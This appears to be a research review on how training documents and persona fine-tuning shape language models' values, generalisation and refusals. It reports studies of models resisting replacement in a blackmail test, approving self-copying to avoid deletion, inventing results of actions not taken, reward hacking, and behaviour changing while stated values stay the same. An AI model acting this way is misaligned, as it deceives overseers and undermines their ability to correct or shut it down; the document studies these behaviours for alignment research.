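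The demonstration used conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The examples are equally consistent with valuing affordable things, liking American things, or simply liking the taste.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. For each spec, they trained a copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about it, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. They then asked both models about subjects that the cheese data didn't cover. The affordability model more often chose cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the America model more often took pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

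To check whether the documents alone could have produced these views, Li and colleagues gave other copies of the model the documents and general instruction training but no cheese preferences. Averaged over four training runs, these copies showed the intended values less often than copies trained on both the documents and the cheese preferences.

Bayes' rule, applied to persona selection, offers a simple explanation of this design. A thrifty character and a patriotic one are equally likely to prefer cream cheese, so examples of that preference can't change the odds between them. The odds depend on how probable each character was before the examples, which the documents change.

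The vegetarian's answers are similarly consistent with both the pliant and the firm vegetarian of the earlier example. An experimenter could write one set of documents about vegetarian assistants who decline such requests and another about vegetarian assistants who respect other people's choices, train a model on each set, and then fine-tune both models on the same answers. If the two models refused at different rates, the documents would have determined what the models learned from the answers. None of these groups reports such an experiment.

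### Repeating the cheese experiment

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six open models. They wanted to know whether the documents and the cheese preferences had an effect together that they didn't have separately. If T is how strongly a model shows the intended value, the joint effect is:

joint effect = [T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

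The first bracket is the effect of the documents on a model that also learned the cheese preferences, and the second is their effect on one that didn't. A positive result means the cheese training strengthened the documents' effect. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160* |
| Gemma | +0.115* | +0.043* |
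| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199* | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084* | +0.062* |

Seven of the 12 results are clearly above zero, though Gemma's result on America only just is. The America result replicated on Llama, the model family Li and colleagues used, but the affordability result did not. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, the cheese training weakened pro-American views in the copies trained on the documents about America. The joint effects are still positive because it weakened those views even more in the copies not trained on the documents. Baines and colleagues ran each combination once and didn't have all the original data, so these figures are rough. They suggest that documents can determine what ambiguous examples teach, but less reliably than the original demonstration implies.

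### Larger safety tests

Li and colleagues also used a version of the blackmail test in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The documents for this test explained, for example, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were one-question conversations without tools.

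| Model | Original rate | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar results for Qwen2.5, with rates of 48% without the documents and 3% with them. For Qwen3 the rates were 14% and 11%, so the documents added little to fine-tuning. Li and colleagues had also found that fine-tuning alone matched the combined method on Qwen3, given enough examples containing written reasoning.

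The same study compared three versions of a spec, all with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind each rule, and a third was as long as the second but had more detailed subrules instead of explanations. Both longer versions led to less harmful behaviour than the bare rules.

Explanations were better at preventing one fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. A religion taught as a list of prohibitions might be open to the same kind of reinterpretation. But the success of the subrules shows that covering more cases also helps, even without reasons.

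### A few examples can outweigh the documents

Baines and colleagues also built a test around a fictional shipping business, where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter of fixed rules that cover qualifications and fair turns but not cost. The other described clerks who maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments where both policies led to the same choice.

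When the policies later conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the more profitable crew 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result in a setting where pretraining could offer little help. When the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite policy, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite being trained on 190 million tokens of documents. The profit-trained model's rate fell to 46%.

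Bayes' rule makes this less surprising than it seems from the token counts. Each assignment on which the two policies conflict is strong evidence of which one the clerk follows, even among thousands of assignments that fit both and so provide no evidence. A worldview dataset could contain a few such examples by accident. If 2% of the vegetarian's answers helped with a beef recipe, those answers might determine whether the model helps with the pig roast.

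After the conflicting examples, the charter-trained model's choices reversed, but it still described the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before. Questioning it about the charter wouldn't have revealed the change.

In the staged dilemmas, training on documents reduced the effect of fine-tuning examples that contradicted the spec. When 2% of the examples contradicted it, Qwen2.5 behaved harmfully 31% of the time with the documents and 65% without them. When 20% did, the rate with the documents rose to 67%, about the same as before any of this training.

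Another experiment bears more closely on refusals that the training data never showed. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but never affected a choice in the examples. Training on the documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, followed these clauses from 19% to 53%. In Gemma 3 27B the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when the researchers removed from the documents every worked case involving the two clauses, leaving only general descriptions.

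A model can act on a rule it has only read about, but it does so more reliably after reading about someone applying it. If the belief explanation were right, knowing the rule should be enough, so this result favours persona selection. The difference may also help explain why the Gramenist model refused less often than the Catholic one, if that gap is real. Most of these results come from one training run each, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they used.

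### Whether the effect survives later training

Anthropic found that the benefits of its constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported much weaker effects. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well in fictional scenarios, another on the same number about AIs choosing badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about maths and code, without any safety training.

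On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models differed as expected, and the one trained on documents about good AIs did best. In realistic tests with tools, the three were indistinguishable on average. In conversation, both document-trained models did at least as well as the third. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making AI safety a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

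These documents also explained why the AI chose as it did, so including reasons isn't enough by itself. The disagreement more likely comes from the reinforcement learning that followed. Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour, which its documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's was unrelated to its documents. Reinforcement learning can also produce broad improvements directly, as Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* when they rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios.

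### Beliefs that affect only some behaviour

Training on documents can make a model hold a new belief quite firmly. Slocum and colleagues (2025), in work that Anthropic published, found that models trained this way defended false claims in debate and after long reasoning, while models that had only been given the claims in a prompt tended to give them up. But how firmly a model defends a belief under questioning is a poor guide to how widely that belief affects its behaviour.

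In 2026 one experimenter trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 generated documents to teach it an invented fact with obvious moral consequences. The documents described a research consortium concluding in 2027 that AI systems with long-term memory count as moral persons. The trained model scored highly on tests of whether it believed this. On 50 questions about an AI that had stolen from its user as payment for degrading work, the share of answers sympathetic to the AI rose from almost zero to 38%, although putting a summary of the invented fact in the prompt raised it further.

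The experimenter then had another model run longer tests in seven scenarios, about five times each. In an interview about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person, although the consortium's finding covered only certain systems from 2027. In one run, it approved of secretly copying itself to avoid deletion. When pressed, it also wavered on whether the consortium existed.

In five workplace scenarios, however, the fine-tuned model behaved much like the original. In one of them, it was asked to delete the memory of an AI that had said it wanted to go on existing, a request that should trouble anyone who believes AIs are persons. In the remaining scenario, the model invented the results of actions it hadn't taken, so its behaviour there is little evidence of how the belief affects what it does.

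The experimenter suspects that the model needed a cue, such as the year 2027, to draw on the belief. Similarly, a model with a vegetarian persona might condemn meat in a discussion of ethics but still write a pig roast menu for a catering job. The documents described a finding about AIs but didn't explain how an assistant should act on it, so the model had to infer the practical consequences, and in most of the scenarios it didn't.

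Training a model on documents that describe how to regard a behaviour can still fail to control what the model learns from that behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (cheating on a task to earn its reward) as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. The researchers then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems, hoping that a model that approved of cheating would not become misaligned in other ways.

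The model trained on the documents became more misaligned than a model that had never seen them. In the model without the documents, a simple instruction during the reward training that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented the wider misalignment. But documents did have an effect when Jose and Stastny used them to link reward hacking with particular ethical stances. The models adopted those stances after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents work better for creating a new association than for overriding an old one.

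If that explanation is right, the pig roast may be a harder case than its mild subject suggests. Chatbots routinely help with recipes, so a model that learns vegetarianism from documents has to overcome a strong tendency to help before it will refuse to give one.

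## Measuring spread across many pairs of datasets

A model trained on a vegetarian's answers might still plan the pig roast because it learned vegetarianism only weakly, or because it learned it well but applies it only to the topics in its training data. A single comparison of the model before and after training can't distinguish these explanations, because both lead to the same low refusal rate.

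Suppose an experimenter trains three models to adopt a vegetarian persona, using questions about food. The in-domain rate is the share of answers to new food questions that express the vegetarian view. The out-of-domain rate is the same measure for questions on topics left out of training, such as clothing and sport.

| Invented model | In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly trained | 20% | 16% |
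| Fully trained | 80% | 50% |
| Narrow | 80% | 16% |

Outside food, the lightly trained model and the narrow one look identical, although the first hardly learned the persona and the second learned it well. Dividing the rate outside food by the rate within it doesn't resolve this. The ratio is about 0.8 for the lightly trained model and 0.6 for the fully trained one, which makes the model that learned less look like the better generaliser. Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how the two rates normally rise together, and measuring that requires many models trained to different strengths.

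Two studies from late 2026 provide this kind of evidence, one by varying how models were trained and the other by varying which values they were trained and tested on. Neither counted refusals of contrary questions, but their methods would suit a study that did.

### A straight line between two rates

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two personas. The unsafe persona gives dangerous advice, such as telling a beginner skateboarder to skip protective gear. The researchers trained it on either medicine or extreme sports and tested it on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. The sycophantic persona agrees with whatever the user believes. They trained it on either law or medicine and tested it on the other subject and on finance, security and sport.

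For each pair of subjects, they trained models with many different settings, including learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². Some models therefore hardly learned the persona and others showed it in nearly every answer. A model judge labelled each answer, and the researchers plotted each model's two rates against each other. The points fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

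Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. It converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. A rise from 84% to 98% therefore counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 84%.

The method comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which Miller and colleagues compared classifiers' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. They explain that a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so it can follow a straight line only over a limited range. The transformed scale has no such limits.

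The intercept α sets the out-of-domain rate for a model whose in-domain rate is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly the out-of-domain rate rises as the model learns more. Take an invented pair of subjects with α = −0.5 and β = 0.6. An in-domain rate of 80% has a probit value of 0.84, so:

−0.5 + 0.6 × 0.84 ≈ 0.00, which converts back to about 50%

An in-domain rate of 20% has a probit value of −0.84, so:

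−0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.84) ≈ −1.00, which converts back to about 16%

The rates for the lightly and fully trained vegetarian models lie on one line, so the difference between the two models is how much they learned. The narrow model lies far below that line, which is evidence that its training generalised less.

*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation isn't always a line. For datasets with spurious correlations, it stayed curved even after the transform. A spurious correlation is a coincidental cue that gives the right answer in training but not elsewhere. Persona data could easily contain such cues, for instance if every question that mentions pork also draws a moral objection.

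### How well the line predicts

When Mukherjee and colleagues pooled all five models, the line explained at least 90% of the variation (an R² of 0.9 or more) in each of the 14 pairs in their main analysis, which were the ten unsafe pairs and the four sycophantic pairs trained on law. One line fitted all five models even though one of them, Falcon Mamba, has a different architecture from the rest.

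Fitting a line to known results is easier than predicting new ones. The researchers therefore fitted the line to four models, used it to predict the fifth, and repeated this for every model and pair of datasets.

| | Unsafe persona | Sycophantic persona |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of subjects | 10 | 8 |
| Median R², each model fitted separately | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Median R², predicting an unseen model | 0.67 | 0.94 |
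| Median error, predicting an unseen model | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |

In 7 of the 50 unsafe tests, the prediction was worse than guessing the unseen model's average. Some of these failures came from models whose out-of-domain rates hardly varied, so a fitted line could do little better than the average. Others may reflect real differences between models. For example, after training on extreme sports, OLMo's slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

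An error of ten points is small compared with the gap between 17% and 80% in the Catholic experiment, but larger than the gap between 8% and 17%. A line with that much error couldn't show whether the Catholic model trained without refusals had changed.

The rates also depend heavily on the judge. The researchers rescored about 547,000 answers with the stricter rubric that Betley and colleagues used for emergent misalignment. Their own judge rated 25.4% of the answers unsafe, compared with 4.3% under the stricter rubric. The points still fell near a line under either rubric, with slopes between about 0.56 and 0.70, so the judge's strictness affects how large the spread appears much more than whether the two rates rise together.

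### Training less, or training different layers

A developer who wants a narrow persona might try regularisation, which restricts how far training can move the weights. On the larger Qwen model, Mukherjee and colleagues tried varying the size of the LoRA adapter and applying weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Neither method changed the slope by more than 0.13 within any pair of subjects. Stronger restrictions mostly moved a model down the same line, so it showed the persona less often everywhere.

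Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern without measuring personas. In most of their runs, the better a model fitted its harmful training data, the more misaligned it became on other questions.

A straight line on the probit scale can look like a late jump in percentages, which could explain why *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* appears to contradict the linear relationship. In that paper, the models that became misaligned had first learned an average of 93% of their coding task. With invented values of α = −2 and β = 1, a model that shows the behaviour 50% of the time in-domain shows it only 2% of the time elsewhere, while a model at 98% in-domain shows it about half the time elsewhere. Stopping early could then avoid most of the spread while giving up little of the learning, even though the model follows the same line throughout.

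Changing which layers were trained did change the slope. These models pass text through a stack of 28 to 64 layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained three neighbouring layers at a time. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave the lower slope in all ten unsafe pairs.

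A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread, because the intercept may differ too. To check, the researchers paired early-layer and late-layer models whose in-domain rates were within two points of each other. Over all 1,450 comparisons, late-layer training lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points. The median reduction was 28 points in the 376 comparisons where both models had learned the persona well enough to give unsafe in-domain answers at least half the time.

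Nobody knows why depth matters. Adding an unsafe activation direction to the original model had its strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope did not decline steadily with depth. That decline did appear in a reading test scored against reference answers, so the judge is unlikely to have caused it.

Results from Domingues and colleagues also suggest that it matters which parts of the model fine-tuning changes. One of their eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed after training on 13 harmful datasets, with an overall misalignment rate of 13.5% before and 13.7% after. Its adapters had trained normally, but the researchers suggest that the adapters reached the attention components, which combine information from different words, in only 16 of the 64 layers.

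The results for sycophancy differed from those for unsafe advice. Early and late layers gave nearly the same line, on which the out-of-domain rate roughly equalled the in-domain rate. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. The form of the questions may also have contributed. In the published examples, whether about law or medicine, a user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief. Li and colleagues found that harmful training spreads less when its format differs from that of the test, so they would probably expect such similar questions to draw similar answers.

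A worldview such as vegetarianism might spread like either persona. If it spreads like sycophancy, a vegetarian model will object to leather about as often as to meat, whichever layers the developer trains. But the tests for both personas covered the same kind of behaviour as the training, on a new subject. Refusing a request is a different kind of behaviour from expressing vegetarian opinions, and no one has measured how much training on the opinions changes refusals.

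### A table of trained and tested values

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, varied the behaviour instead of the subject. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or helping adults with legal but risky choices. They trained a separate model on each of 49 values and tested each model on all 66.

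They made eight such tables, from four base models and two training methods. The first method was supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 generated answers per value. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 4,000 pairs of answers per value, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The 17 values left out of the rows had too little preference data.

The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. In one scenario, a gardener with no time for research demands a plain yes or no on whether to prune his roses before a frost. A judge scored how well each reply followed the value being tested, and the average over scenarios gives an adherence score between 0 and 1. If a is the adherence before training and a′ the adherence after, the generalisation score G is:

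G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rose or stayed the same

G = (a′ − a) / a if adherence fell

A positive G is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved, and a negative G is the share of the original adherence that it removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's adherence to a value is 0.40. If training on another value raises this to 0.70, G is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5. If training lowers it to 0.10, G is −0.30 / 0.40, or −0.75. Adherence changes by 0.30 in both cases, but the fall gives a larger G in size because it is divided by the original 0.40 rather than the 0.60 left to gain.

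The second formula keeps the score from falling below −1. Domingues and colleagues use the first formula for both rises and falls, which would give a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 a score of −4. When Liu and colleagues tried this on one of their tables, a few extreme scores, as low as −6.2, distorted the averages.

To check for weak learning, we can look at the 49 cells in the table that show how well a model learned the value it was trained on. These cells averaged between 0.26 and 0.42, depending on the model and method. For the smaller Qwen model trained with DPO, they averaged 0.33, while the average absolute change on other values was 0.18, so training on one value moved the others about half as much as the target.

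The spread depended more on the training method than on the model. Tables made with the same method correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, even across model families, while tables made with different methods correlated at 0.58 to 0.69. The Catholic and Gramenist models learned from supervised examples alone, so preference training on the same doctrines might produce a different pattern of refusals.

### Predicting spread before training

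Liu and colleagues then asked whether they could predict the table without training the models. The simplest predictor is the similarity between the written definitions of two values, as measured by a separate model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. Its rank correlation with G was 0.05, which is close to useless.

Predictors based on the model's own activity did much better. The researchers had the base model write answers that supported each value and answers that opposed it, and took the difference in internal activity as that value's direction. They then measured how closely the directions of two values aligned. The best of these methods reached a correlation of 0.45. They could have reached at most about 0.89, because alignment is the same in either order, while training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty.

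A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but the contrast with 0.05 matters for personas. A developer who reads a list of religious rules may guess badly which ones will spread together, because a rule's wording reveals little about how the model represents acting on it.

Li and colleagues' distance measure gives a related prediction for individual prompts instead of whole values. Before harmful training, a prompt's distance from the training data had almost no correlation with how harmful the model's answer was (−0.07). The strong correlation appeared only after that training, so distance reflected the effect of the training, not harmfulness already present in the prompts.

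The internal directions also helped predict how firmly a model would hold to several values at once. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted an earlier reply in which the assistant acted against its values, had the user write "Tell me more", and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models trained on sets with better aligned directions returned more often, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between the written definitions was only 0.12, which was not significant. A model may therefore be more likely to return to its values after a lapse if they fit together internally than if they are a loose collection of rules.

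Several of the 66 values concern refusal, although the study didn't count refusals. One is to refuse to help anyone get around constitutional limits on power, and another is not to refuse low-risk requests just because of unlikely misuse. The instructions for producing the supervised examples stated that the assistant never acts against its value, "even if the user asks it to". Some of the training answers may therefore have been refusals on principle, which the Catholic experiment tried to exclude.

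### What a refusal version would need

Researchers could borrow from both designs to study refusals. They would train models on several worldviews, at several strengths, and plot how often each model refuses contrary questions against how strongly it expresses its worldview on the trained topics.

Every contrary question would need a harmless partner of the same form. Son and colleagues had a language model write matched pairs of prompts in which only the reason for refusing could change, while the sentence type and approximate length had to stay the same. They also added harmless controls from the same template. A vegetarian version might pair "Plan a pig roast for forty guests" with "Plan a corn roast for forty guests". If refusals of the pig roast rise from 10% to 46% and refusals of the corn roast from 2% to 9%, the scores on Liu and colleagues' scale are 0.40 and 0.07, so most of the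 change is specific to the worldview.

The labels also matter. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reported refusals separately for XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. It also judged refusal and harm separately, because a model that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily helped.

Several worldviews are necessary because any one may be unusual in, for example, how often its followers appear in pretraining text. Each model should answer the contrary questions of every worldview, which would extend the two-by-two design that the Catholic experiment left incomplete. If a vegetarian model also refuses to help with contraception, it has probably become more cautious in general.

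Results should also be reported separately for each worldview. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, pairs of models with the same overall misalignment rate typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, four times the difference expected from chance in the choice of test items. An average over worldviews could hide differences just as large.

Results also vary between training runs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* trained 12 open models on insecure code with two random seeds each. Two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. An experimenter using one seed could have classified those three either way. Mukherjee and colleagues used one seed throughout, as did Domingues and colleagues.

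The choice of model may matter even more. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied unwarranted refusals by models with personas assigned in the prompt, and found that these refusals depended most on the model, strongly on the task, and less on the prompt's wording. If the same holds for trained personas, adding models and kinds of request would be more useful than adding paraphrases.

Studies should also use more questions. An observed refusal rate of 20% on 40 questions is compatible with true rates from about 10% to 35%. With 200 questions, the range narrows to about 15% to 26%.

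Persona training may also push refusals in the opposite direction. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* that training on any of the values they tried made models more validating and sycophantic, although training on positive values also made them safer. A vegetarian model could become both more opposed to meat and more sycophantic, and its refusal rate would show only the net effect. Measuring sycophancy on unrelated questions would help separate the two effects.

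Most importantly, the study should report in-domain strength beside every refusal rate. The Catholic experiment didn't, so nobody knows whether its two models held Catholic views equally firmly. An experimenter could test the permission explanation directly by plotting refusal rate against in-domain strength. If non-moral refusals give a model permission to refuse, models trained with them should refuse more often than models trained without them that express the worldview equally strongly, and so fall on a higher line. If the non-moral refusals only help the model learn the worldview, both groups should fall on the same line.

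Such a study is feasible. Testing four worldviews with three seeds, three training lengths, and data with and without non-moral refusals would require 72 fine-tuned models for each base model. For comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues had more than 1,400 runs to choose from when they matched early-layer models with late-layer ones.

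## Role or belief: evidence from inside the model

A refusal rate doesn't show why a model refuses. A model fine-tuned on a vegetarian persona that declines to plan a pig roast may now represent "killing animals for food is wrong" as true, or it may only be playing a vegetarian, as a meat-eating actor could. It would decline in either case, but its behavior might differ between the two once the user argues back, or when it takes some reasoning to see that a request conflicts with vegetarianism. Several groups have looked for this difference in models' internal activity.

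### What a truth probe measures

A truth probe, such as the one Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used, estimates whether a model represents a statement as true. To train one, researchers give the model statements whose truth they know, record its internal state at the last token of each, and fit a weight to every number in that state:

s = w · h + b

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h is the internal state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and s is the raw score. Marks and Tegmark showed in 2024 that large models represent truth along a roughly linear direction, so a classifier this simple often works on new kinds of statement.

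Raw scores aren't comparable between models, so researchers rescale them:

calibrated score = (s − average s of false statements) / (average s of true statements − average s of false statements)

The calibrated score is 0 for a typical false statement and 1 for a typical true one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raw scores average −4 for false statements and +4 for true ones. If training moves a claim's raw score from −3.6 to −3.2, its calibrated score rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

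A probe can pick up anything that distinguished the true statements from the false ones in its training data. True statements may also be more likely to appear in text, or fit together better, so the probe's score may reflect likelihood or coherence instead of belief. Outdated science is a hard case because old books state it as fact.

A probe's score can also depend on context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes replaying existing role-play conversations to a Gemma model, including one about AI consciousness. The model's representation of what was factual stayed roughly constant for generic questions but changed a lot for others. Gemma hadn't written these conversations, so reading a role-play can be enough to change the score.

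### Five ways to change a model

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black used truth probes to test whether a persona changes what a model represents as true. They needed characters with well-documented false beliefs on subjects the model otherwise gets right, so they chose people from the past. Their 15 personas were ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

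For each persona, the researchers generated 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed and 120 false claims on matching topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether carries light waves, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. A model that had only become worse at recognising falsehoods would shift equally on both sets.

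The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B each persona in four ways: a detailed system prompt, up to 32 biographical facts in the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, and Open Character Training. For comparison, they used a fifth method with no historical persona, training the model on bad medical advice, which made it misaligned.

Open Character Training is the method Maiya and colleagues developed for their 11 personas. It has three stages:

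1. The developer writes a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. A teacher model answers a set of prompts with the constitution in view, and the student model answers them without it. Direct preference optimisation then moves the student towards the teacher's answers and away from its own.
3. The student writes about itself in character and holds conversations with a copy of itself. The developer fine-tunes it on 12,000 of these texts.

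The third stage adds details that the constitution lacks and makes the character steadier. In one test, the original model gave an ordinary reply, and the user then wrote "Tell me more". A classifier identified the persona in the follow-up with the F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.95 mentioned earlier. Without the third stage, the scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.84.

### Which claims the models defended

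Sturgeon and colleagues combined the probe with two behavioural tests. In one, they inserted a false claim as the model's own first reply, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." and counted how often the model defended the claim. In the other, they followed the claim with a question whose answer depended on it, and counted how often the model reasoned as if the claim were true. The fine-tuned personas kept their system prompts during both tests.

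| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Probe shift | What the shift measures | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | Rise on falsehoods the persona believed | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | Rise on believed falsehoods minus rise on rejected ones | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Rise on denials of atrocities and praise for their perpetrators | 56% | 82% |

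After ordinary fine-tuning, the model played its character convincingly. It identified as the character in 98.4% of its answers about who it was, but it usually gave up the character's false beliefs under mild pressure. As Darwin, it withdrew the claim about the aether but stayed in character, beginning "I confess I am no physicist". The persona still had some effect, since the model defended only 0.5% of the falsehoods its character would have rejected. It defended 64.9% of the character's true beliefs.

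Open Character Training led to much firmer commitment. Models trained this way also denied facts from after their character's time 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The smaller Qwen3 8B defended 41.6% of the believed falsehoods after this training, compared with 17.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The probe shifts in the table for the three methods are less comparable than they look, because each measures something different. The +0.124 also comes from layer 30, where a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on text in chat format. The comparison is fairer at layer 56, where the probe did work in that format. The gap between believed and rejected falsehoods at that layer was +0.201 for Open Character Training and −0.029 for ordinary fine-tuning.

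The size of the gap is uncertain. Character training changed the truth direction itself, so the researchers trained a new probe on each model to get the +0.201 figure. The original probe gave a gap of only +0.04 at the same layer, but +0.39 after they recalibrated its scale on the trained models. All three estimates are positive, but the largest is about ten times the smallest.

The misaligned model's results are also hard to interpret. Its behavioural rates cover 13 categories of statement, including simple geography, while its probe shift covers only the two categories about atrocities. It defended false claims at high rates in every category, although the probe score for simple factual errors hardly moved (+0.01). It defended true statements only 35% of the time, so a general refusal to back down doesn't explain this. Something besides a change in belief seems to have made it defend false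 claims.

For the personas made by ordinary fine-tuning, the probe did partly predict which claims the models would defend. They defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above it.

### Does a refusal need belief?

A model probably doesn't need to believe its persona's views to give a first refusal. The Catholic and Gramenist models had ordinary fine-tuning, so their closest match in the table is the model that defended 14.2% of its claims. That model stayed in character with almost no change in its probe scores, and refusing a contrary question takes only one reply in character.

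More training data might not produce belief either. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a persona of the mathematician Ada Lovelace on 7,049 examples, the same number they used for the misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended 3.3% of its claims, and the misaligned model defended 45.8% in the same test. But the comparison with the Catholic model is loose, because that model started from a base model and was trained on a religion rather than a named person.

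If refusals come only from playing a role, a user should be able to talk the model out of them fairly easily. A vegetarian model might refuse to write a menu for the pig roast, then apologise and write it when told that many vegetarians would help, while staying in character. An experimenter could follow each refusal with one line of mild pressure and count how many refusals survive. If the refusals depend on belief, more of them should survive in models whose probe scores for the doctrine rose more.

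However, persistent refusals wouldn't prove belief, because stubbornness can be part of a persona. A constitution for a devout believer, for example, might describe someone who never gives way on matters of faith. Training on it would teach the model to keep refusing whether or not it represented the doctrine as true.

It is also unclear how well a probe can read moral beliefs. The statements Sturgeon and colleagues used for the misaligned models included moral claims, such as that torturing animals for entertainment is wrong. A truth probe separated the true and false versions well across the whole set. But almost everyone agrees about that example, while people disagree about the ethics of eating meat.

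A persona can also change how a model refuses without changing what it refuses. Maiya and colleagues asked several versions of Llama 3.1 8B where to buy steroids. The original model refused flatly. The caring, sarcastic, casual and poetic versions also refused, each in its own style, and the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger. Because the original model already refused, the example doesn't show that a persona can create a refusal.

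### Persona vectors and persona features

Researchers can also look for the character inside the model. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, activation directions for character traits. According to Maiya and colleagues, Chen's team extracted each vector from the activity that a written description of the trait produced. Researchers can add a vector to change how strongly the model shows the trait, or measure activity along it to monitor the trait, including during fine-tuning. The direction Wu and colleagues found for self-beliefs is a similar tool.

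Strong steering tends to lower a model's general ability, and it can produce a cruder persona than training does. In Maiya and colleagues' comparison, a model judge found the character-trained answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. When asked about vaccines, a model steered towards sarcasm produced a string of capital letters and hyphenated nonsense.

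OpenAI's researchers took a different approach in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They didn't choose a trait in advance but searched for whatever had changed in misaligned models. Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal state down into a sum of features:

h ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of a feature, and each a is how active that feature is. For any one token, nearly every a is zero, so researchers can study the few active features by reading the passages that activate them most.

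The researchers trained the autoencoder on activity from GPT-4o's pretraining text, which gave about 2.1 million features. They then compared GPT-4o's activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most and added each one to the original model to test its effect. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly.

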